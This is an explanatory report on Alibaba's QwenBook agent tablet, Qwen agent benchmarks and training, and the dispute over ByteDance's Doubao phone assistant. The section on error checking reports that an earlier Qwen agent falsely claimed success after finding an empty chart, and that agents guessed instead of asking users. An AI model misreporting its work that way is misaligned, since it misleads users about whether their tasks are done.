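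ifanr, Caixin and Sina give no permission rules for QwenBook. They also don't explain what happens when another company's agent is involved, although Sina's item presents work across several agents as one of the machine's purposes. If Lin's agent hands the layout to a different agent, someone has to decide whether Lin's approvals carry over.

### How long the data stays

Alibaba's description of the store also gives no time limit for keeping data. A longer history makes the agent more useful, since it can find a decision from two years ago, but it also exposes more if someone steals the tablet or gets into the account. Some data stays useful longer than other data. Lin may want to keep finished reports for years but keep the record of opened windows for only a week.

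China's Personal Information Protection Law requires companies to tell people how long their personal data will be kept, and to keep it no longer than the purpose requires. Alibaba will therefore probably have to state a retention period before it sells QwenBook, at least for data that reaches its servers. It is less clear whether it must do so for data that stays on the tablet under the owner's control.

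Deleting a recording completely is difficult because its contents may be stored in several places. If Lin deletes only the audio file once the copies are printed, the transcript may remain in the store, and the agent could still use it to quote the meeting word for word. The searchable passages made from the transcript, the history of the agent's actions and any data kept by the cloud service may also remain.

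## What the prototypes showed

Reporters described the hardware of the QwenBook prototypes fairly well but said little about how the agent performs. At the Snapdragon Summit in Hawaii, IT之家 saw the device only in Qualcomm's promotional video. ifanr described the Hangzhou prototype, and Caixin published an agency photograph of it. Neither IT之家 nor ifanr mentions a reporter giving the agent a task.

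IT之家 describes the video, then returns to its earlier reporting on QwenBook before covering the touchpad, the port and the desktop. Those details may therefore come from earlier photographs or from Hangzhou, not from anything its reporters saw in Hawaii.

### The limits of a demonstration

A trade show demonstration is weak evidence of reliability, because the presenters choose the tasks. If the agent completes ten of twenty rehearsed tasks and the presenters show only those ten, visitors see no failures from an agent that failed half its rehearsals. Even if the tasks were chosen at random, ten successes would leave a lot of doubt, because an agent that fails 26% of the time still has about a 5% chance of completing ten in a row.

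Presenters can also prepare the agent's store of past work. If it contains only one old report, the agent can't pick the wrong one, which it might do after six months of real use.

The speed of a demonstration depends partly on the venue's network and on how busy the cloud models are. If each call takes four seconds longer on a busy weekday, a thirty-step task takes two minutes longer. To measure battery life, a tester has to run the machine from full to empty under a known workload. Ten minutes at a stand is also too short to check whether an agent works through the night.

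Visitors could have checked some claims quickly. For example, they could have tested what the small model can do offline by turning off the Wi-Fi and asking for a summary of a file they had brought, but ifanr doesn't mention anyone doing so.

### The keyboard, pen and screens

IT之家 and ifanr mention a large touchpad on the detachable keyboard. An owner could write on the tablet alone during a meeting and attach the keyboard afterwards to edit. The touchpad suggests that Alibaba expects people to do plenty of ordinary desktop work on QwenBook, if only to correct what the agent has written.

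Besides the key that opens the AI, Sina lists a set of "Skill" keys but doesn't explain them. In agent software, a skill is usually a saved set of instructions for one kind of task, so each key probably starts a particular skill. One key might turn a recording into a list of decisions, for example. The user wouldn't have to describe the task, and the model wouldn't have to select a skill. An accountant and a teacher would probably want different skills, but it is unclear whether owners can reassign the keys or how many there are.

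QwenBook may have two status displays. ifanr places a small second screen on the tablet's back. When the user closes the machine like a laptop, this screen faces up and stays visible. The Taipei reporter 何 (2026), in *阿里巴巴發表 Qwen Book AI 筆電 搭載 Omarchy 系統與專屬 AI 功能*, instead describes a status screen called "AI Island" above the keyboard. A screen there would help someone who is typing, but closing the machine would probably hide it. 何 may also have put the rear screen in the wrong place, since the article contains other mistakes.

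Wherever it is placed, a status display is more useful on an agent computer than on an ordinary laptop, because an owner who misses a request for approval holds up the whole task.

According to 何, pressing the stylus lightly at its tip starts a conversation with the AI. Speech and pointing work well together because an instruction like "Make this shorter" is ambiguous until the user touches a paragraph with the stylus. It is unknown whether the microphone is in the stylus or the tablet, which would affect how well the AI hears a quiet instruction in a noisy room.

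The tablet also has a USB-C port that can connect to a docking station, a box that adds more connectors. Many docks let a user attach a monitor, a wired network and a full-size keyboard through one cable. Because the port is on the tablet, a dock should work even without QwenBook's own keyboard.

### The desktop

IT之家 compares the desktop to Apple's macOS. A row of app icons runs along the bottom, and the user can place windows freely and talk to Qwen at any time. The app center includes DingTalk and Alibaba's cloud drive, and ifanr also lists WPS.

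This conventional design is probably sensible for office workers who already know how to use a desktop. But it reveals little about "OS as Harness", because an ordinary Android tablet with a chat window could run the same three apps and look the same in a photograph.

A demonstration of the agent copying a figure from a DingTalk conversation into a WPS spreadsheet would have been more informative, but ifanr doesn't report seeing anything like that.

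### The processor

QwenBook almost certainly uses a Qualcomm chip, since Qualcomm would be unlikely to promote a tablet with a competitor's processor at its own event. The exact chip is much less certain. One account names the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5, a high-end phone chip that Qualcomm introduced in 2025. IT之家's summit article doesn't name a chip, and ifanr writes that Alibaba had not disclosed the processor.

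Both accounts can be right. Someone with access to a prototype might find the chip's name in its settings or on a card at the stand, and Alibaba could still choose a different chip for the finished product. It had a reason to consider one, because Qualcomm launched two newer phone chips that same week, according to a Caixin headline.

If the finished QwenBook uses the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5, its memory could deliver roughly 85 gigabytes per second, as in phones with that chip. At 4-bit precision, the small model could then generate at most about 38 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. A slim tablet might not sustain that speed, though, because processors slow down when they get hot.

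### Android or Omarchy

The best evidence on the operating system comes from IT之家, whose reporters learned from official staff that it is based on Android. IT之家 doesn't name the staff or their employer, but their answer was directly about this device. It is also consistent with the device's use of a phone chip, since Qualcomm normally supplies Android software for those.

何 instead reports that QwenBook runs Omarchy, and that Alibaba invested $3 million to develop it. Omarchy is a version of Linux by David Heinemeier Hansson, a Danish programmer known as DHH. Linuxiac's *Arch-Based Omarchy Linux Distro Lands a Massive $8M Boost* describes it as a system for developers that emphasizes keyboard commands and text-based programs. It combines Arch Linux with Hyprland, a program that arranges windows side by side.

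The claim that QwenBook runs Omarchy seems to come from two smaller facts. Alibaba Cloud pledged money to Omarchy's foundation on 22 September. The next day, Sina reported that QwenBook and Omarchy would jointly explore a new desktop system for agents. By 26 September, 何 was reporting that QwenBook ran Omarchy and that Alibaba was paying for its development. 何 also describes Qwen3.8-Max as built into the machine, although that model is far too large for a tablet.

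The desktop is further evidence against 何's version. 何 describes the same app bar, movable windows and Alibaba apps that IT之家 described three days earlier, and IT之家 had already reported that this system is built on Android. Omarchy normally tiles its windows and relies heavily on the keyboard. Alibaba could adapt it to look like macOS, but nothing in the prototype's appearance suggests that it did.

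The choice of system affects which apps an owner can use. DingTalk, WPS, Alipay and WeChat all have Android versions, and most Chinese consumer apps are built for phones first. ifanr reports a similar advantage for Google's Googlebook laptops, whose system also builds on Android and can run Android apps without an emulator. Google's app store doesn't operate in mainland China, so Alibaba would need its own store or a partner's. Some Android apps also stretch awkwardly across a large screen or lack features of their desktop versions. Missing features could matter to an office worker whose spreadsheets depend on macros, small programs that automate repeated steps.

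Omarchy would offer a better range of programming tools but fewer everyday apps. WPS, DingTalk and WeChat have Linux versions, while many shopping, banking and travel apps don't. Developers have traditionally built Arch Linux for Intel and AMD processors. Snapdragon chips use a different instruction set, so Alibaba would also need a suitable version of the system and working drivers for the tablet's screen, pen and sleep mode.

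The two systems also differ in how much an agent can reach. Android gives each app its own private storage, which other apps can't open. An ordinary assistant app can read the screen through Android's accessibility service, but only if the user allows it. Because Alibaba makes QwenBook's system, it could give its agent more powerful permissions, such as capturing the screen and simulating touches. The agent would then see whatever an app displays, but not necessarily the app's files. Apps can mark a window as secure, which normally blanks it in screenshots. Alibaba could change its version of Android to ignore that setting, but banks might then stop their apps from running on QwenBook.

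On a typical Linux desktop, the programs a user starts can open most of that user's files. An agent could read last month's report directly and compare it with the new draft, without help from the word processor's maker. Hyprland also accepts typed commands and can return a list of open windows as text, which suits a language model. But with this file access, an agent that misunderstood an instruction could damage many more files than it could on Android, so Alibaba would probably have to add some of the barriers between programs that Android already has.

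QwenBook could still involve both Android and Omarchy. Some Android devices can run a full Linux system in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one. The agent could work there while the user stayed in Android. Omarchy could also run on one of Wuying's cloud desktops and appear in a window on the tablet, which would avoid the driver problem. Or Alibaba could sell the first QwenBook with Android and save Omarchy for a later model.

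The last possibility fits the evidence best, because staff said the current system builds on Android, and replacing it a few months before the planned release would be risky.

### Alibaba Cloud's pledge to the Omacom Foundation

The Omacom Foundation is a nonprofit that DHH set up in 2026 to support Omarchy. DHH writes in *Omacom Foundation launches with $23.7 million* that Alibaba Cloud joined on 22 September and will give $1 million a year for three years, but he doesn't mention QwenBook there.

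Alibaba Cloud joined on the foundation's standard terms. Each "Founding Corporate Patron" gives either $3 million in cash or $1.5 million in tokens, which are credit for using AI models. DigitalOcean, another cloud provider, made the same cash pledge earlier in September. Omarchy's *DigitalOcean joins as a Founding Corporate Patron with $3 million* (2026) describes that money as general support for developing, maintaining and spreading Omarchy, not as funding for a particular device.

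According to DHH, the foundation also holds the trademarks, pays for infrastructure, promotes the work, and supports the open-source projects that Omarchy depends on. One of these projects is Hyprland. Linuxiac reports that the foundation will sponsor it for three years, with an option for two more, so that its creator can work on it full time. Hyprland also runs on other versions of Linux, so some of Alibaba Cloud's money may benefit people who don't use Omarchy.

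Backing the foundation also doesn't commit anyone to selling Omarchy computers. Michael Dell, the head of Dell Technologies, is one of twelve people who each gave $1 million, but ifanr lists his company among the makers of Googlebooks. Omarchy is open source, so Alibaba could have adapted it without paying anything. However, the foundation will hold the trademarks, and Alibaba might need its permission to advertise a tablet as running Omarchy.

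The timing suggests some connection with QwenBook, since Alibaba Cloud joined the day before Sina reported the joint project. Alibaba Cloud may have pledged the money to begin that work, or simply to get good publicity among programmers during Alibaba's conference. $1 million a year would pay for only a handful of experienced engineers, so if Alibaba wants a new desktop system for agents, its own staff will probably have to do most of the work.

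### Specifications still missing

According to ifanr, the specifications that Alibaba had not published by 23 September include the processor, the memory, the NPU's speed, the battery and the details of the small model. IT之家, ifanr and Sina also don't report details such as the screen size, the weight and the cameras.

| Missing detail | What it would help a buyer judge |
|---|---|
| Processor and NPU speed | How quickly the tablet can read a long document offline |
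| Memory | Whether the small model can stay loaded while several apps are open |
| Small model's version and precision | How good its offline answers are likely to be |
| Context length | Whether a whole meeting transcript fits into one request |
| Battery capacity | How long the tablet can work away from a charger |
| Mobile network connection | Whether the cloud models are available away from Wi-Fi |
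| USB-C speed and video output | Whether a dock can connect an external monitor |
| Cameras | Whether the tablet suits video calls and scanning paper documents |
| Screen size and weight | Whether it is comfortable to write on for an hour |

Alibaba had probably settled many of these details already. Manufacturers usually need months to prepare tooling, order parts and test a device, so most of the hardware for a tablet due at the end of the year would need to be final by September. Memory is easier to change late, because manufacturers often fit different amounts to the same circuit board. The small model is easier still to change, since Alibaba could replace it with a software update even after the tablet goes on sale.

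## Benchmark tests of the Qwen models

None of the September accounts of QwenBook includes a test result for the device. The closest evidence is the scores of Alibaba's models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks graded in a fixed way. This evidence is indirect because a score depends on the harness and permissions a model had during the test, and QwenBook's harness is new. Most of the scores are also for large models that run in data centers, so they are weak evidence about the small model on the tablet.

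### The two cloud models

Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August 2026 with scores on dozens of tests. The most relevant to QwenBook is OSWorld-Verified, which gives an agent a working desktop and a short job, such as completing a spreadsheet. A script then checks the files and settings. gentic.news' *Holo3-35B-A3B* reports that the test has 369 tasks, or 361 without those that need Google Drive, and that humans score 72.4%.

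Qwen3.8-Max scored 86.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 85.0%, according to 华尔街见闻's *性能与Anthropic Fable 5相当！阿里巴巴发布千问3.8-MAX，2.4万亿个参数，长程自动编程表现出色*. The 1.1-point gap amounts to four of the 361 tasks and is smaller than each score's standard error of about 1.8 points, so the two models effectively tied.

Qwen's model card gives further agent scores for Qwen3.8-Max. CometAPI, a company that sells access to AI models, reproduces Alibaba's figures for Qwen3.8-Flash.

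| Test | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-Flash | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWorkBench (long office and professional tasks) | 74.8 | 73.9 | 75.9 | 71.5 | 72.3 |
| JobBench (work tasks) | 53.4 | 55.7 | 57.4 | 45.4 | 48.4 |
| Toolathlon Verified (tasks that need many software tools) | 72.5 | 73.5 | 77.9 | 74.9 | 76.2 |
| AndroidWorld (tasks on a simulated phone) | 85.3 | – | 88.8 | – | – |

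Flash comes within about a point of Max on two of these tests and beats it on JobBench, so QwenBook could leave more steps to Flash, the cheaper model. But Max's scores date from its launch, before Alibaba updated the model on 2 September. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is a separate model, which CometAPI describes as a preview of a new architecture, so its scores don't apply to the Flash model in the prototype.

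Alibaba produced many of these numbers itself, and CoWorkBench is an in-house test. On another test, SkillsBench, Alibaba ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code, OpenAI's in Codex and its own in OpenCode, so some of the differences may come from the harness rather than the model.

The independent testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Qwen3.8-Max first on its Agentic Index on 6 August, with 55.4 points, ahead of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, according to 华尔街见闻's *Artificial Analysis榜单*. The best earlier Chinese model, Kimi K3, had 50.1. 东方财富网's *阿里更新旗舰模型Qwen3.8-Max 前端编程能力跃居全球第一* (2026) reports that after the September update, Qwen3.8-Max also led Code Arena's ranking for web programming with 1,691 points. However, that ranking doesn't measure how well a model operates a computer. All these results date from late summer, and newer rivals have come out since.

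Some of the scores don't apply to the downloadable version of Qwen3.8-Max. According to Qwen, that version accepts only text, while the one Alibaba hosts also accepts images. If a company ran the downloadable model on its own servers, its agent could call commands but not read screenshots.

### An agent trained on real phones

Alibaba's July 2026 *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* describes in more detail how the company trains a model to operate devices. The report doesn't mention QwenBook, and ifanr reports that the prototype uses other cloud models. The report is still evidence of what Alibaba can build, even if none of it ends up in the tablet.

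At each step, the model receives a screenshot and the output of any commands it has run. It can click, type commands, call an outside service, ask the user a question, or end the task and declare success or failure.

Commands made up 40.7% of the model's actions on OSWorld-Verified. In one task it had to find a particular photo among many, so it wrote a script that pasted them all onto one sheet and then looked at the sheet once. When the model sends several actions together, it sends an average of 3.1. It once issued 21 actions in a row to fill in an email and open the attachment window, then stopped to see what had appeared.

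Much of the training took place in simulated phones, desktops and browsers, up to 10,000 of them at once. Simulations are easy to reset and grade, but they leave out much of what goes wrong on a real phone, so the team also used more than 100 physical phones with over 150 apps. A scheduler moved tasks away from broken phones, and a simulated user supplied missing information or approved payments.

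In the team's study of an older model, Qwen3.7-Plus, 24.7% of the model's failures on real phones came from misreading the screen. In a typical mistake, it took the gray hint in an empty search box for typed text and kept trying to delete it. Pop-ups and similar interruptions caused another 18.2% of failures. QwenBook's prototype is based on Android and runs Chinese apps, so its agent would probably meet the same obstacles.

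Training had three stages. The model first learned to imitate good steps from recorded attempts. It then received rewards for single actions, with extra practice on recurring errors such as marking a message as finished without sending it. Finally, it attempted whole tasks, and a program checked the device's final state.

That last stage compares several attempts at the same task. Each attempt earns a reward r of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and its "advantage" is (r − mean) / standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from these attempts. The system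 therefore trains mostly on tasks that the model sometimes completes, and keeps testing the harder ones until the model begins to succeed.

### How it scored

The table gives results for the main version of Qwen-UI-Agent, which has 27 billion parameters. Seed 2.1 Pro is a ByteDance model.

| Test | What a task asks | How it is graded | Qwen-UI-Agent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | A short job in desktop programs | A script checks the final state | 79.5% | Claude Opus 4.8: 83.4% |
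| OSWorld-v2 (OSWorld 2.0) | A long job across programs and websites | Many checkpoints on the final state | 40.0% partial progress, 13.9% fully completed | Claude Opus 4.8: 54.8% and 20.6% |
| WebArena | A job of several steps on working copies of websites | Scripts check the answer or the site's state | 73.6% | People: 78.2% |
| MobileWorld | A long job across apps on a simulated phone | A program checks the phone's state | 82.1% | Seed 2.1 Pro: 73.2% |
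| MobileWorld-Real | An everyday job on a real phone with Chinese apps | Five AI judges vote | 92.2% | Seed 2.1 Pro: 88.7% |

The MobileWorld score covers the 117 tasks that an agent can do through the screen alone, with at most 50 steps each. With a limit of 100 steps, the score rose to 85.5%, so some of the failures were tasks that the agent hadn't finished in 50 steps.

The WebArena score is hard to compare with others. The team found wrong reference answers and faulty grading scripts, and corrected them before reporting its results. With the corrections, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 71.9%. The Qwen Team and XLANG Lab's *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a report on a different Alibaba agent, lists a score of only 65.6% for the same Claude model. That agent scored 64.2%, but Qwen-UI-Agent's nine-point lead over it is not a reliable measure of how much better Qwen-UI-Agent is at using websites.

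MobileWorld-Real is the closest of these tests to everyday use, but it has the loosest grading. The team built the test itself, with 409 tasks in 104 apps. Because outsiders can't inspect the internal state of most commercial apps, five AI judges read the record of each attempt and vote. On 666 attempts, their verdict matched that of human experts 92.8% of the time. The 7.2% disagreement rate is about twice the agent's lead over Seed 2.1 Pro, so the ranking is less certain than it looks from the score.

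The judges also excluded attempts that failed because of the environment, such as an expired login or a lost connection. This is reasonable for comparing models, but to an owner these are still failures, so the success rate in daily use could be well below 92%.

### Why the two OSWorld scores differ

OSWorld-Verified and OSWorld 2.0 run desktops in the same way but have very different tasks. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports a median human working time of about two minutes for the OSWorld-Verified tasks and 1.6 hours for the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

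One of the new tasks is to file a travel expense claim. The agent has to follow a PDF guide, take amounts from messy receipts, match them with email and bank records, and find an employee number that appears only in an old report. Partway through, a new email changes what it should claim, and at one point the evidence conflicts and the agent should ask the user. This is closer to the office work Alibaba has in mind for QwenBook than a two-minute spreadsheet job is, and the test's programs include WPS.

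The grading differs too. OSWorld 2.0 checks the final result of each task against about 27 checkpoints on average. Each task gets a score s between 0 and 1, and *RSIAgent* (2026) sets out how to combine the scores over N tasks:

- partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N
- binary score = 100 × (number of tasks with s = 1) / N

If the checkpoints had equal weight, an agent that passed 26 of 27 would get 96% of the partial credit for that task and none of the binary credit. Qwen-UI-Agent's 40.0% is a partial score. Its binary score of 13.9% is the one comparable to 79.5%, which makes the gap even wider.

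Task length explains a good part of Qwen-UI-Agent's drop from 79.5% on the older tasks to 13.9% on OSWorld 2.0. Agents need about 30 steps for one of the older tasks, while Qwen-UI-Agent averaged 136 steps per task on OSWorld 2.0. If every step is equally reliable and one failure ruins the task, a success rate of 79.5% over 30 steps implies that each step succeeds about 99.24% of the time. At that reliability, Qwen-UI-Agent would have completed about 35% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks rather than 13.9%. This estimate is rough, since tasks vary in length and the 30-step figure comes from other agents, but it suggests that the individual steps are harder as well.

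*OSWorld 2.0* points to the same conclusion. The agents it tested could operate the programs, but they forgot stated conditions, missed messages that arrived during the task and guessed when they should have asked. They did worst when they had to find or keep track of information that the instructions didn't contain. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that would take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the models in that comparison completed any task that would take a person more than 163 minutes.

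Small differences on this test mean little. Qwen-UI-Agent's lead over GPT-5.5 in fully completed tasks, 13.9% to 13.0%, is one task out of 108. Scores from different papers may also cover different tasks. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) used all 108 from the June version, while *RSIAgent* used 82 from the August version and gave a zero to one that failed to start.

The test is also not wholly independent of Alibaba, because Liu Dayiheng of the Qwen team is one of its authors. The results show no obvious favoritism, though, since Qwen3.7-Plus came last of the seven models tested, completing 2.8% of the tasks.

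The Qwen model was also one of the cheapest, at about $3.80 per attempt, compared with $72 for Claude Opus 4.8 in its best run. Dividing by the success rates gives about $136 per completed task for Qwen and $351 for Claude. But a Qwen user would have to look through about 35 failed attempts for each successful one, and that time would soon cost more than the model.

### Newer results and a harder test

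By August, Alibaba had improved considerably on these figures. *Qwen-CUA* describes an agent that works only from screenshots, using a mouse and keyboard. It scored 86.2% on OSWorld-Verified and completed 18.5% of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0, with a partial score of 48.4%. A larger version, Qwen-CUA-Max, scored 87.6% on OSWorld-Verified and completed 21.2% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, with a partial score of 53.3%. Alibaba's best agent now matched Claude Opus 4.8 but still left almost four out of five long tasks unfinished.

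Qwen3.8-Max itself was scored on another hard test, Agents' Last Exam, which has more than 1,000 tasks from experts in 55 professional fields, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). Agents work in real software on Windows and Linux, using both the screen and commands, and graders compare the agents' files with hidden reference solutions. Qwen's August figures give Qwen3.8-Max a pass rate of 27.0%, the same as Claude Opus 4.8 and below GPT-5.6 Sol's 30.6%. Qwen3.8-Max's predecessor, Qwen3.7-Max, passed 11.8%.

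*OSWorld 2.0* notes that only 34% of the exam's public tasks have graphical software as their main tool. The exam therefore tests professional work more than skill with a screen, which suits the QwenBook, whose agent is supposed to rely on commands. But 27% is far below the 86.1% that Alibaba advertised for OSWorld-Verified, and a buyer who wants finished reports should give the lower figure more weight.

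### Whether commands help

Alibaba's plan for OS CLI is based on the assumption that an agent works better when it can call commands as well as use the screen. The evidence so far is mixed. *Qwen-CUA* includes an experiment on MyPCBench, a test built around one fictional person's files and accounts. The researchers ran the same tasks with and without Bash, a standard command line.

| Model | Steps, screen only | Steps with Bash | Score, screen only | Score with Bash |
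|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7 | 69.3 | 53.4 | 51.6 | 41.8 |
| Qwen-CUA | 63.6 | 49.1 | 58.7 | 55.1 |

Both models finished in fewer steps but did worse. The researchers say this is because the models hadn't learned when to switch between the two. Qwen-UI-Agent, which was trained with both, has 27 billion parameters and completed 13.9% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, while Qwen-CUA has 397 billion and completed 18.5%. The comparison isn't controlled, but it fits the idea that a model has to train with the commands it will use.

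Bash is also hard to use because the model has to write each command correctly from scratch. OS CLI's commands could be easier if they have fixed names and inputs. But they are new, so a model's training data can't include many examples of them. Alibaba would probably need to train its models on OS CLI, and each new app would add commands that weren't covered in that training.

### Models small enough for the tablet

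Qwen-UI-Agent has a version with 4 billion parameters, the same size as the model in the QwenBook prototype. They may be different models, since Alibaba has released others of this size. For the small version, the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* gives only how often the model finds the right place on a screen when told what to look for, with no results for whole tasks.

| Test of finding things on a screen | 4 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
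|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-V2 (ordinary phone, web and desktop screens) | 94.9% | 97.5% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro (dense professional software) | 67.8% | 76.6% |
| UI-Vision (desktop programs) | 51.6% | 70.0% |

The small model is nearly as good as the large one on simple screens but falls behind on crowded ones. Training for this kind of work matters, because the general-purpose Qwen3.5-4B scored only 32.6% on UI-Vision.

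Other teams' agents give some idea of how well a model this small handles whole tasks. PhoneBuddy-4B completed 53.5% of the MobileWorld-Real tasks, and GELab-Zero-4B completed 31.3%. A better-trained model might score much higher, but these results support Alibaba's decision to leave harder work to the cloud. Offline, QwenBook will probably be more useful for single steps, such as summarizing a file, than for whole tasks.

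### How errors add up, and how checking helps

If a task has 20 independent steps, a 98% success rate per step gives about a 67% chance of completing the whole task, and a 99% rate gives about 82%.

By the same arithmetic, the small model's results on ordinary screens look less reassuring. If each click were as hard as those in ScreenSpot-V2, a model with 94.9% accuracy per click would complete a 20-click task without a miss about 35% of the time. At 97.5% accuracy, it would do so about 60% of the time.

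Real agents can notice a failed step and try again. If a step succeeds with probability p and a check catches a failure with probability c, allowing one retry raises the step's chance of success to p + (1 − p) × c × p. When p is 98% and c is 90%, the 20-step task succeeds about 95% of the time.

That assumes the retry is as likely to work as the first attempt, but it is often less likely to, because whatever caused the mistake is still there. An agent that has misunderstood which month the user meant will probably choose the wrong file again. If a retry works only half the time, the task succeeds about 80% of the time with the same check. In such cases, trying a different method or asking the user is more useful than repeating the step.

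*OSWorld 2.0* found that agents spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them. In the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, training on whole tasks raised the share of attempts with at least one check by 14.7%, and false claims of success fell by 11.2%. In one case, the earlier version of the model used a script to count the charts in a file, found one, and finished, even though the chart was empty. The later version reopened the file to inspect it, found that another open copy of the program would overwrite the chart, closed that copy, and fixed the problem.

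Each check takes time, and some have to happen before the agent acts. An agent can reopen a saved spreadsheet and correct a mistake, but it has to check an email's recipient and attachment before sending it.

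## What comparable devices show

Several companies already sell devices with an agent built into the operating system, so their buyers have tried some of what Alibaba plans for QwenBook. The most similar are the phones that run ByteDance's Doubao assistant and the Googlebook laptops that went on sale in October 2026.

### Why AI companies want their own devices

The main argument for making a device is that the owner of the operating system decides what an agent may access. Huxiu describes the current wave of AI hardware as a contest for this control. It quotes the computer scientist Alan Kay, who said that people who are really serious about software should make their own hardware. Devices also gather different material. A phone holds its owner's chats and purchases, while a tablet like QwenBook would hold documents and material from meetings.

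Android's INJECT_EVENTS permission lets a program send taps and swipes to other apps as if the user had touched the screen. According to Huxiu's *豆包手机与超级App围墙的第二次交锋* (2026), a program usually gets this permission only if the phone maker signs the program with the private key used for the maker's own system software. ByteDance couldn't have obtained the permission just by putting an app in a store.

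ByteDance, however, obtained a manufacturer's permissions without making a phone. The Chinese telecoms company ZTE builds the hardware under its Nubia brand, and ByteDance supplies the assistant. Huxiu's *豆包二代手机幕后* (2026) reports that ByteDance had approached Honor, Samsung and OPPO without reaching a deal, and that most leading phone makers prefer to develop their own models. ZTE had more to gain because it has dropped out of the leading group since 2012, when it shipped 65 million phones. An AI company can therefore get these permissions from a manufacturer, but perhaps only from one that needs the help.

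PCs already give installed programs much of this access. LatePost's *新豆包手机备货数十万台，AI不再硬操作头部应用* (2026) cites the desktop programs of the leading AI companies outside China as examples. QwenBook's Android-based prototype is closer to a phone in this respect.

The main objection is that app makers can still block the agent. Device permissions don't extend to an app maker's servers, where the company can log a user out or reject an order that looks automated.

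### The first Doubao phone

ByteDance and ZTE released the Nubia M153 on 1 December 2025 as a technology preview. It cost 3,499 yuan, and all 30,000 units sold out that day. Its assistant, which worked by tapping the screen, could buy from a single shop or compare prices across several. When asked for a pair of shoes, it would search Taobao, JD.com and Pinduoduo, collect coupons, put the cheapest pair in the basket and leave the user to pay.

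深蓝财经's *突发！豆包想操纵手机，被腾讯和阿里们集体“封杀”* (2026) dates the first forced logouts from WeChat to the next day, 2 December. Users saw a warning about an abnormal login environment. On 3 December ByteDance withdrew the assistant's ability to operate WeChat. Taobao users then ran into login problems and requests to prove they were human, and some banking apps showed risk warnings. On 5 December ByteDance announced limits on the assistant's use in financial apps, in games and for collecting rewards that apps pay for activity. Alipay also restricted the assistant.

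WeChat said it had taken no special action and that existing security checks might have caused the logouts. This explanation is plausible. *关于豆包手机二代，我最关心这10个问题* (唐, 2026) reports that later technical analyses pointed to the combination of INJECT_EVENTS and screen reading, which WeChat's systems classified as a script or plug-in.

Pony Ma, chief executive of Tencent, which owns WeChat, was more openly hostile. He told staff that Tencent opposed using black-market plug-ins to record people's screens and send the recordings to the cloud, and called this extremely unsafe and irresponsible. Doubao replied that its assistant used only the capabilities it needed, with the user's explicit permission, and that it neither stored the data it processed in the cloud nor trained on it. This doesn't fully answer the privacy concern, because a screenshot of a chat also contains messages from people who never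 gave permission.

App makers also had commercial reasons to reject ByteDance's Doubao phone. 定焦One's *被半个互联网拒绝，豆包手机有解吗？* (2026) argues that they depend on controlling what users see and how long they stay. If an agent compares shoes and places the order, Taobao still makes the sale but loses the chance to show advertisements along the way. ByteDance would face the same problem on its own video app, Douyin, which relies on advertising.

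Second-hand prices roughly indicate how much the restrictions reduced the phone's value. According to Huxiu's account of the partnership, resellers at first asked more than 10,000 yuan for the phone, but the price fell to between 2,000 and 3,000 yuan after apps from Alibaba and Tencent blocked the assistant. Some of that fall was probably due to the novelty wearing off, but the phone ended up selling for less than its launch price.

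### What the second phone changed

In July 2026 LatePost reported that the next Doubao phone would stop using simulated taps to operate the leading apps and would use only the interfaces they provided. The Nubia NaviX Ultra, which went on sale on 16 September from 5,999 yuan, only partly fits that description. According to 唐, its assistant tries MCP and A2A first, then falls back on simulated taps and asks a person to confirm. LatePost is also the source of most early details about QwenBook, and the finished product could likewise differ from them, even if they are well sourced.

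ByteDance also published rules for automated taps, the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP). 凤凰网科技's *豆包手机助手推出GUI合作协议 支持第三方应用自主选择* (2026) explains that an app maker can refuse all automation or forbid particular actions, such as taking screenshots, simulating input or changing content. For the first 30 days, from 14 September, the assistant operated only system apps, ByteDance's own apps and apps whose makers had agreed. After that, ByteDance treated makers who had not responded as having consented, and could gradually open their apps to the assistant according to risk. A maker can still refuse later.

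Huxiu's *豆包手机，给大家留了30天冷静期* (2026) compares this default to a neighbor who walks in unless the door is locked. The default matters most for small developers, who may never have heard of SAEP. The essay points out that the phone still has the INJECT_EVENTS permission, so app makers have to trust ByteDance to respect a refusal. It also cites a new financial-industry standard that bars agents from reading or operating a financial app's screen without the institution's permission. ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, was among the companies that issued the standard.

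The notice period ended on 14 October, and ByteDance published a list of apps that had refused to work with its Doubao phone assistant. 吕 (2026), in *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列*, counted 151 apps, while 东方财富网's *150余款应用拒绝接入！豆包手机助手还能怎么玩？* (2026) gave 155 later that day. By 吕's count, three quarters of the apps belong to four groups: Tencent and its affiliates (65), Alibaba (23), the video company Kuaishou (14) and the delivery company Meituan (11). The list covers a tiny share of all Chinese apps, but it includes WeChat, Taobao, Alipay and the apps of several banks.

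吕 suggests different reasons for different apps: messaging apps hold private conversations, shops and banks have to settle who is liable for a mistaken payment, and games have to keep out cheats. The AI chatbots DeepSeek and Kimi also refused. Mistaken payments are a much smaller risk for them, so the main reason is probably that they compete with Doubao and their makers don't want them to become tools inside its assistant.

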